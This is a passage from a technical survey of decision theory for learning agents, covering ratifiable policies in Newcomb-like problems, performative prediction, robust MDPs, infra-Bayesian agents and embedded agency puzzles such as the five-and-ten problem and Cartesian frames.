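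A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because it may never find out that an action it has abandoned is better. The actions it still uses must be equally good, but any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this condition. Such a learner might keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but only because it stopped exploring early enough.

### Learners that never settle

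In the philosophy problem *Death in Damascus*, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits where he expects to find the agent. Bell and colleagues set the average reward for each city at 10 times the probability that the agent goes to the other one. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time, for an average reward of 5. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except for a small and shrinking share of the time when it explores. It can't converge to this policy because it never chooses both cities equally often.

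A *softmax* learner, which chooses by the Boltzmann formula, can do so. It starts with nearly random choices at a high *temperature* (the inverse of $\beta$), and as the temperature falls it chooses the action with the higher estimate more often. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this version, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. It earns 6.67 on average, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo.

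The temperature in round $n$ was $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, and did at least 20,000 runs for each value of $\alpha$. The agents reliably found the two-thirds policy when cooling was slow enough. Fast cooling is risky because at a very low temperature even a tiny difference between the estimates makes the agent choose one city almost every time. The curve of success rates had a distinct kink at $\alpha = 0.5$, which remained when they did 510,000 runs for each of several values of $\alpha$ near it.

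Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy chooses all three equally often. Near that policy, each action earns more the more often the agent takes it, so an agent that slightly favours one action comes to favour it even more. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never converge in this problem.

They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same is true of *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*. The agent plays against an opponent with the same policy and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Mixing the three actions equally is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns −3 on average. Always picking rock earns 0, because every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat rock.

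None of five softmax runs showed any sign of converging. In all five runs of an ε-greedy learner with 1% exploration, the agent switched from one action to the next at longer and longer intervals, much like the players in Shapley's example of fictitious play. Failing to converge benefits this agent. It picks its current favourite action 99% of the time, so most rounds are draws and it loses only about 0.09 per round, compared with 3 under the ratifiable policy.

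The long-run share of each action may settle even if the policy never does. For ε-greedy learners in problems with one state, Bell and colleagues prove that if the shares settle, every action with a positive share must earn the same when the agent always takes it. In the modified Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so a learner whose shares settle must choose one city almost every time. With ordinary exploration that city is Aleppo, and the learner earns about 5 instead of 6.67.

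### Cautious cars

Bell and colleagues' main practical example is the autonomous car. Suppose a company randomly chooses each day whether its car drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat the car the same way every day. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, though its journeys take slightly longer, and the company concludes that its cars should always drive carefully.

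Once such cars are common, people learn that the cars rarely take risks and begin to cut in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying cautious autonomous cars. The company's experiment compared actions under a fixed policy, so it could not show what would happen when the policy changed. Giving way resembles taking both boxes, because it is the better choice on each occasion but gives the car a reputation whose harm outweighs those benefits.

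A game theorist might model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses a best response. In an NDP, the environment may respond in any way. Bell and colleagues argue that an NDP suits human drivers better, since people reason badly about rare events such as crashes and have only a rough idea of how the cars behave. But the company needs data to predict the drivers' response with an NDP, whereas a game-theoretic model can predict it without data if the drivers are rational.

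When the other side does respond rationally, ratifiability often coincides with familiar game theory concepts. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and best responds to it, only maximin policies can be ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it.

An agent could avoid these failures by estimating the values of whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, it would find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues mention early work on learning such estimates but doubt that anyone yet knows how practical this is. Infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst of a set of possible environments, also evaluate whole policies and handle Newcomb's problem in their own way.

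### Environments that simulate the agent

In an NDP, the environment responds to the agent's current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, by Samuel Allen Alexander and colleagues, lets the environment run copies of the agent on any history, including one that never happened. Such an *extended environment* can base its rewards on what the agent would have done. In *Pseudo-visibility*, Alexander and Pedersen (2022) explain that an NDP's environment can query the agent's present policy, while an extended environment can query how the agent would act after any training.

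In one example, the agent passes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In a room without a button, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would push the button and gains 1 if it wouldn't.

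An agent that pushes with probability $p$ earns $0.5 - p$ per room on average, so it should never push. Four standard learning methods averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. Even the best score corresponds to pushing about 74% of the time. Pushing a button earns a reward with no later penalty that the agent can observe, so the learners had no evidence that their tendency to push caused their losses in the other rooms.

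Extended environments can also distinguish between agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always picks Left. A second agent also picks Left, except that it would pick Right if it had already picked Right before. The exception never comes up, so no ordinary environment can reveal it, but an extended environment can simulate each agent on a history where it has already picked Right and reward the two differently.

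Alexander and colleagues use this to improve some learners with a *reality check*. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it concludes that the history isn't real and repeats its first action from then on. In ordinary environments the history is always real, so the modified agent behaves like the original.

The modification helps in environments such as the one that rewards an agent for acting as it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. A Q-learner's actions depend on its rewards, so sooner or later the simulated copy, with its rewards set to zero, is given a history containing an action it would not have taken. The copy then freezes, and from that point on the environment rewards one fixed action, which a Q-learner can easily learn. The agent does well because its copy has become predictable, so it doesn't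 have to work out what the copy would do. The reality check can't help with the buttons, because that simulation changes only what the agent sees in the current room and leaves its past actions intact.

Alexander and Pedersen propose a use for such environments in video games. A guard learns in an environment that simulates how the guard would act if the player were invisible and penalises the guard for acting differently. The guard should learn to ignore the player most of the time but accept the penalty when the player is about to steal the treasure.

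### Predictions that change what they predict

A statistical model can also affect the data it is meant to predict. If a bank expects someone to default on a loan, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of such cases, *performative prediction*, in 2020. Using a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data $z$ from a distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on $z$. The theory distinguishes two kinds of good model:

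$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when we account for its effect on the data. A *stable* model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model is the counterpart of a ratifiable policy.

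Suppose the bank predicts the same probability of default $\theta$ for everyone, and the actual default rate is $0.1 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is $(z-\theta)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If the bank starts by predicting 0, 10% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 0.1, and 15% default. The predictions rise towards the stable value of 0.2, where the average loss is 0.16. Predicting 0 is optimal, with an average loss of 0.10, but each retraining moves the bank further from it.

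"Optimal" here refers only to accuracy. If the default rate is $0.4 + 0.5\theta$ when the model predicts $\theta$, the stable model predicts 0.8. The optimal model predicts that everyone will default. This prediction raises the default rate to 90%, which makes borrowers more predictable and the model more accurate.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

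Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data shift when the parameters change, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma > 0$ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards. For the bank, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 2, so $\rho$ is 0.5 and each retraining halves the distance to the stable value.

If $\rho$ is above 1, retraining can diverge. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will take $\theta$ minutes, and so many drivers react that it takes $100 - 1.5\theta$. A prediction of 40 is stable. But if the app predicts 42, the road takes 37 minutes. After retraining, the app predicts 37, the road takes 44.5, and the errors keep growing.

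The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas related theories make assumptions about what people want. Smoothness is a weaker assumption than rationality in one respect, because people may respond for any reason. But the smoothness assumption fails when decisions depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

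In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. They prove that if a learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, an equal mixture of all the models it has used is stable up to an error of $\text{Regret}_T/T$. The algorithm's regret guarantee holds even when the data depend on its own models, so no single model would have done much better on the data that arrived. The rest of the proof shows that random variation in the data averages out. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond.

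For the bank's loss function, retraining on all past data brings the expected error below 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. By contrast, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when $\rho$ is above 1, even if one exists.

The theorem uses ordinary regret, which compares models on the same data, so it has the same weakness that let an agent defect forever against tit-for-tat without regret. Every stable mixture of the bank's models has an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the optimal model.

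### Policies that read other policies

Two agents may also respond to each other's policies. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets −2, so neither has a reason to switch.

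This program is fragile because a single extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. FairBot, a program from 2014, instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written differently. But no program can predict the behaviour of every other program, and in practice another agent can't make sense of a neural network's millions of parameters.

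*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents policies as source code and uses a language model to read them. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads one player's code, writes a policy for the other player in response, and revises that policy using error messages and the results of trial games. It alternates between the players for a fixed number of rounds, and the method keeps the best pair of policies.

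In three small coordination games, the pairs quickly reached the best joint result. One was a version of Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where ordinary learners often end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 10. The pairs needed only one update in that game. The main difficulty is not knowing what the partner will do, and reading the partner's code removes it. In a harder game, where two players must meet at each item of food to collect it, some policies came close to the best known score, but average performance was unstable and fell in later updates.

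The players in these tests shared their rewards, so neither had anything to lose by revealing its code, unlike an agent in the matching game whose opponent wants a mismatch.

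## Planning for the worst of many possible environments

A Bayesian agent can count on learning only if its hypotheses include the true environment. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that in the most realistic case they don't, because the real world is too complex. But an agent that can't describe its environment exactly may still know something about it, such as the range in which some probability lies. It can apply Wald's maximin rule to the set of all environments that fit what it knows. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about these environments, meaning it doesn't assign them probabilities.

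### Robust MDPs

A *robust MDP* replaces the transition law of an ordinary MDP with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible laws, the *uncertainty set*. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return,

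$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\; \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big].$$

If Nature can choose the worst law separately for each state and action, the values satisfy a *robust Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

For the fishing boat, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the east lake was worth 20 and staying in the west was worth 10. Suppose a day-long attempt to cross to the east succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.8. In the worst case, an attempt is worth $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 10) = 9.9$, so the robust agent stays in the west. An agent that assumed the midpoint, 0.45, would try to cross, because retrying after each failure would be worth about 16.

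This equation is valid if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that Nature's choice in one place never restricts its choice in another. Real uncertainty often isn't rectangular. Suppose a steady wind helps the boat in one direction and hinders it in the other. Crossing east succeeds with probability $p$ and crossing back with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability that both crossings succeed at the first attempt is $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.09. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.01.

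Modellers accept this extra pessimism because the general problem is hard to solve. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. In the proof that Grand-Clément presents, a traveller with no choices earns 1 at every visit to a home town. Nature sets the probabilities of taking each road out of a town, but the probabilities of entering each town must also add up to 1, so its choices at different towns are linked. With $n$ towns, Nature can hold the traveller's return down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if some route visits every town exactly once before coming home. Deciding whether a road network has such a route is NP-hard.

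With a rectangular set, Nature makes one independent choice per state, as a policy does. Finding the worst law for a fixed policy is then itself an MDP, with Nature as the agent and the rewards negated.

The condition has two versions, and the matching game illustrates the difference. Under *sa-rectangularity*, Nature chooses separately for each state and action. It could make both Left and Right fail, so the agent can guarantee nothing. The weaker *s-rectangularity* lets the laws for different actions in the same state depend on each other. If the other side has picked Right, Left fails but Right succeeds, so the agent can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin. An optimal policy may therefore have to randomise under s-rectangularity, but it never has to under sa-rectangularity.

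Grand-Clément also shows when memory helps. Suppose the other side in the matching game either always picks Left or always picks Right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that tosses a coin every round is guaranteed 5 on average. An agent that tosses a coin in the first round and then copies the other side's choice is guaranteed $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$ on average. But if the uncertainty set also contains every mixture of the two laws, it contains a fair coin, against which every policy earns 5 on average. In general, if an s-rectangular set is closed and contains all such mixtures, some policy that ignores the past is optimal, so learning during play can't improve the guarantee.

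The agent can still build the set from earlier data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true law, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its guaranteed value.

### Sets of measures with offsets

Infra-Bayesianism combines this worst-case planning with Bayesian learning. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent tries to learn properties of an environment that it can't describe completely. In the matching game, the other side might pick Left in every even round and follow a program too complicated for the agent to describe in odd rounds. One hypothesis can be the set of all environments in which the other side picks Left in even rounds. If the agent believes this hypothesis, it can pick Left in those rounds and toss a coin in the others. If the other side can't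 foresee the tosses, the agent is sure of an average of 0.75 per round.

The basic object is an *a-measure* $(\lambda\mu, b)$. It consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$. An *infradistribution* $\Psi$ is a set of a-measures that meets some further conditions. The agent scores a policy by its *lower expectation*, the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives to the return $f$:

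$$\underline{\mathbb E}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

The scale and the offset are there for updating. When the agent observes an event $L$, it changes each a-measure as follows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu(L), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f\cdot \mathbf 1_{\text{not }L}\big], \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu(\cdot\mid L).$$

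The scale is multiplied by the probability of what happened. The offset grows by the value the agent would have received, on average, in the branches now ruled out.

Kosoy and Appel explain the need for the offset with an example. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

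Saying "tails" after tails helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads, so every good plan includes it. If the agent also says "tails" after heads, it earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. If it says "heads" after heads, it earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so an agent that simply conditioned each of them would see no difference between its options. Either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian agent also records what it would have earned after tails:

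| Environment | Scale | Offset | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent still prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. A final step rescales the set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. In this example, the step subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which turns the two worst-case values into 0 and 0.5.

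An agent that plans for the worst of a set of environments should count the rewards it would have received if a toss had come out differently. These rewards differ between environments, so they affect which one is worst, and an agent that ignored them could abandon its own best plan halfway through. A Bayesian agent can ignore them because they add the same amount to the value of every action. If the set contains only one ordinary probability distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

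### Encoding a predictor

The environments in these sets respond only to actions, so none of them can represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. But the worst case depends on the policy, and Kosoy and Appel use this to bring the predictor back in. They create one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever does something that the expected policy would not do, it receives an unlimited reward, which they call *Nirvana*. For Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing and 1 in the transparent box, the rewards are:

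| Agent's policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Take both | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

A wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor were always right, and takes one box.

With unlimited rewards, this works only for policies that don't randomise. A random policy would sometimes depart from any prediction, so its expected reward would be unlimited in every environment. Kosoy and Appel instead treat randomising as an action, such as pressing a button on a random number generator that belongs to the environment. This also covers biased generators and ones that a predictor can read.

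*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a newer version without infinite numbers, in which losses lie between 0 and 1. When an action contradicts the prediction, the probability of that branch drops to zero, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. Since Nature tries to make the loss large, it again has no reason to choose a wrong prediction.

One of its examples is *XOR blackmail*. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost \$1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter asking for \$1,000 in just two cases: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying loses \$10,990 on average, compared with \$10,000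 for a policy of refusing.

The encoding gives the same two numbers. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay and Nature chooses the prediction that it will refuse. The letter then arrives only if there are termites. The agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this branch is removed and no loss remains. Nature therefore chooses the correct prediction, which gives a loss of \$10,990. Refusing gives a smaller loss, so the agent refuses. An agent using causal decision theory also refuses, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so each of the two classical theories gives the wrong answer in one of these cases.

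The encoding can fail if a wrong prediction prevents the situation that would show it was wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. Nature can choose the prediction that the agent would take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and can't prove the prediction wrong. Being willing to take only the full box therefore no longer improves the worst case.

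### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many a-measures, but the agent stores only the corner points of the set, since the other points never determine the worst case. When the researchers gave it a single a-measure with the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, the two agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandits.

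In a second test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step in any way, even to the agent's disadvantage. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per step below that of the better arm, whereas always pulling the first arm could leave an agent 0.5 below. However, the Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

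For Newcomb's problem, they used payoffs of 10 for one box and 11 for both if the predictor expects one-boxing, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The agent takes one box with probability $p$. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ expects one-boxing with probability $q = p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)$, so the average reward is

$$10q + (1-p) = 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11).$$

The last bracket is positive when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, so one-boxing is best above 0.55 and two-boxing is best below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested except 0.55, where all policies earn the same.

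The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, so it did not have to discover them. It differed from a Q-learner in comparing whole policies, and neither learning nor worst-case reasoning had much to do with its success.

The *trap bandit* is a better test of caution. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was the 0.7 arm but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was safe. "Greedy" agents always chose the arm with the highest estimated value, while the others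 used Thompson sampling.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
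| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was right, but its median regret was over 60 times higher when its prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did badly, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent.

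These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

### Is the agent too cautious?

With those losses, an agent that had to commit to one arm should avoid the higher-reward one if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, because $0.04 \times 9.6 = 0.96 \times 0.4$. So a Bayesian agent doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. A prior of 20% would be enough, although the true figure is 99%. The experiment shows that a prior below 4% can be disastrous, but not that worst-case planning is superior. Still, someone with no idea of the probability has good reason to be cautious in this problem. Even Savage's regret rule favors avoiding the higher-reward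 arm, since avoiding it can lose about 40 in a run and pulling it can lose 960.

Critics of maximin also worry that an agent which takes every possibility seriously will be paralysed. Infra-Bayesianism partly answers this by letting an agent assign probabilities to some hypotheses while keeping Knightian uncertainty within each one. Suppose the agent assigns 95% to the hypothesis that the coin lands Left 70% of the time, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does. Left therefore scores $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$ and Right scores 0.285, so the agent picks Left as usual. If it had Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses instead, both actions would score 0 and it would have no reason to prefer Left.

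An agent's performance therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties get probabilities. In the trap bandit, the experimenters chose not to assign probabilities to whether the world was safe or risky, which protected the agent in risky worlds but made it do worse in safe ones. The theory gives no general rule for making this choice.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which of its hypotheses holds, and so which guarantee it can rely on. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies bandits in which each arm has a set of possible reward distributions instead of a single one. Regret here is how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true sets. In one special case, the paper's general bound grows like $D^2\sqrt N$ over $N$ rounds, where $D$ is the dimension of the problem, which is weaker than the $D\sqrt N$ achieved by earlier work. With ten dimensions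 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the general bound is 0.1 per round and the earlier one is 0.01. The paper leaves open when such algorithms can run efficiently and how to extend them from bandits to environments with states. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies such bounds for a broader class of problems.

An agent can fall only slightly short of the guarantee and still do much worse than the best policy for the actual world. Measured against that policy, the regret of Aryal and colleagues' agent still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world it keeps losing 0.4 per pull, because pulling the worse arm without incident, however many times, can't show that the better arm is safe.

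## Agents that are part of their environment

The agents in the earlier sections reason outside their environment. A flood could change what the fishing agent observes and earns, but not how it reasons. A real agent's environment can also change its reasoning. An AI system runs on a physical computer, so heat can slow it down, a fault can alter its memory and an engineer can rewrite its program. If the environment's laws also determine what the agent does, the environment is no longer just a function from actions to observations, because it also produces the actions.

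Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring developed this idea in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme version, the agent is only a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment, and that machine may run, change or erase the bits. The best agent of at most $\ell$ bits is the one with the best expected future when a designer places it there at the start. In simplified notation,

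$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{|\pi|\le \ell}\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\; \mathbb E_\nu\big[u \mid \text{the memory starts with } \pi\big],$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the designer's probability for environment $\nu$ and $u$ is the utility of everything that happens. The formula contains no actions or observations, so it also covers agents that wear out or rewrite themselves.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that this definition relies on an extremely intelligent designer who considers the world from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that the extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

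### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no fixed channels for actions and observations, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Each difference creates a problem. Emmy has to choose an action when her choice is just another fact about the world, and she has to model a world too large to fit in her head. If she builds a smarter successor, it has to keep her goals. Her own parts must not work against her either. For example, a subprogram for making money might pursue money at the expense of the goals it was meant to serve.

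The five-and-ten problem illustrates why choosing is difficult for an agent that is part of its environment. An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent and its world are two short programs, and the agent knows both. The world's program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent's program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, the agent takes the \$5. Otherwise, it takes the \$10.

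If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the \$5. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5, I get 5, and if I take the \$10, I get 0".

1. Suppose a proof of $P$ exists. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.
2. $P$ is then true. The agent does get 5, and the second half holds because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can work through steps 1 and 2 itself, since it knows its own program. It can therefore prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true.
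4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can also prove the statement. So a proof of $P$ exists, and the agent takes the \$5.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the \$10, the expected result of taking the \$10 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of taking the \$10, which is zero.

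One repair that Demski and Garrabrant consider is to have the agent look for any proof of what each bill is worth, starting with the shortest. The agent then takes the \$10 in this simple world. But if someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof can become the shortest one.

Adding some uncertainty avoids the division by zero, but the resulting expectations may be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly, because it would be malfunctioning if it did, and it is making a mistake if it goes left only for that reason.

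The agent could also take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn what happens. This often works, but it measures the effect of an unpredictable action, which may differ from the effect of a habit. In one example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone whose policy is to steal. The autonomous car company made the same mistake when it tested careful driving on random days.

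People who know that they will take the \$10 can still easily imagine taking the \$5. The problem matters to Demski and Garrabrant because no formal theory explains how people do this, not because they expect future machines to choose the \$5.

### Several boundaries in one world

An outsider can put a different agent into the problem and see whether it earns more, which makes the right answer seem obvious. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the outsider has already decided which part of the world is the agent. In 2020, Garrabrant introduced *Cartesian frames*, which leave that decision to the modeller. A frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options, one from each set.

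Suppose the captain of the fishing boat picks a lake and the mate decides whether to fish:

| | Mate fishes | Mate rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Captain picks east** | East, with a catch | East, no catch |
| **Captain picks west** | West, with a catch | West, no catch |

If the captain is the agent, the rows are the agent's options and the mate is part of the environment. If the mate is the agent, the rows and columns swap. If the whole crew is the agent, the matrix has four rows and a single column, because nothing is left for the environment to decide. The four worlds are the same in each case, but what the agent can ensure differs. The captain can ensure that the boat is in the east, and the mate can ensure a catch, but only the crew can ensure a catch in the east.

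A frame represents observations through the agent's options, so it doesn't need a separate channel for them. If the captain can see whether the mate is fishing before choosing a lake, the matrix gains two rows: "east if the mate fishes, otherwise west" and "west if the mate fishes, otherwise east". In this sense, an agent can observe a fact if it has an option for every way of making its choice depend on that fact.

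So an agent can't observe something it also controls. If the captain could see which lake the boat would be in, one of the captain's options would be "west if we will be in the east, otherwise east", and no possible world is consistent with that option. Demski and Garrabrant note the same problem with an agent that always does the opposite of any prediction it hears. A predictor can be right about this agent only if the agent doesn't hear the prediction.

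Frames make it easy to compare boundaries, but they don't solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem fails to work out the results of options it won't take, whereas a frame's matrix already contains the result of every option.

### A world bigger than the agent

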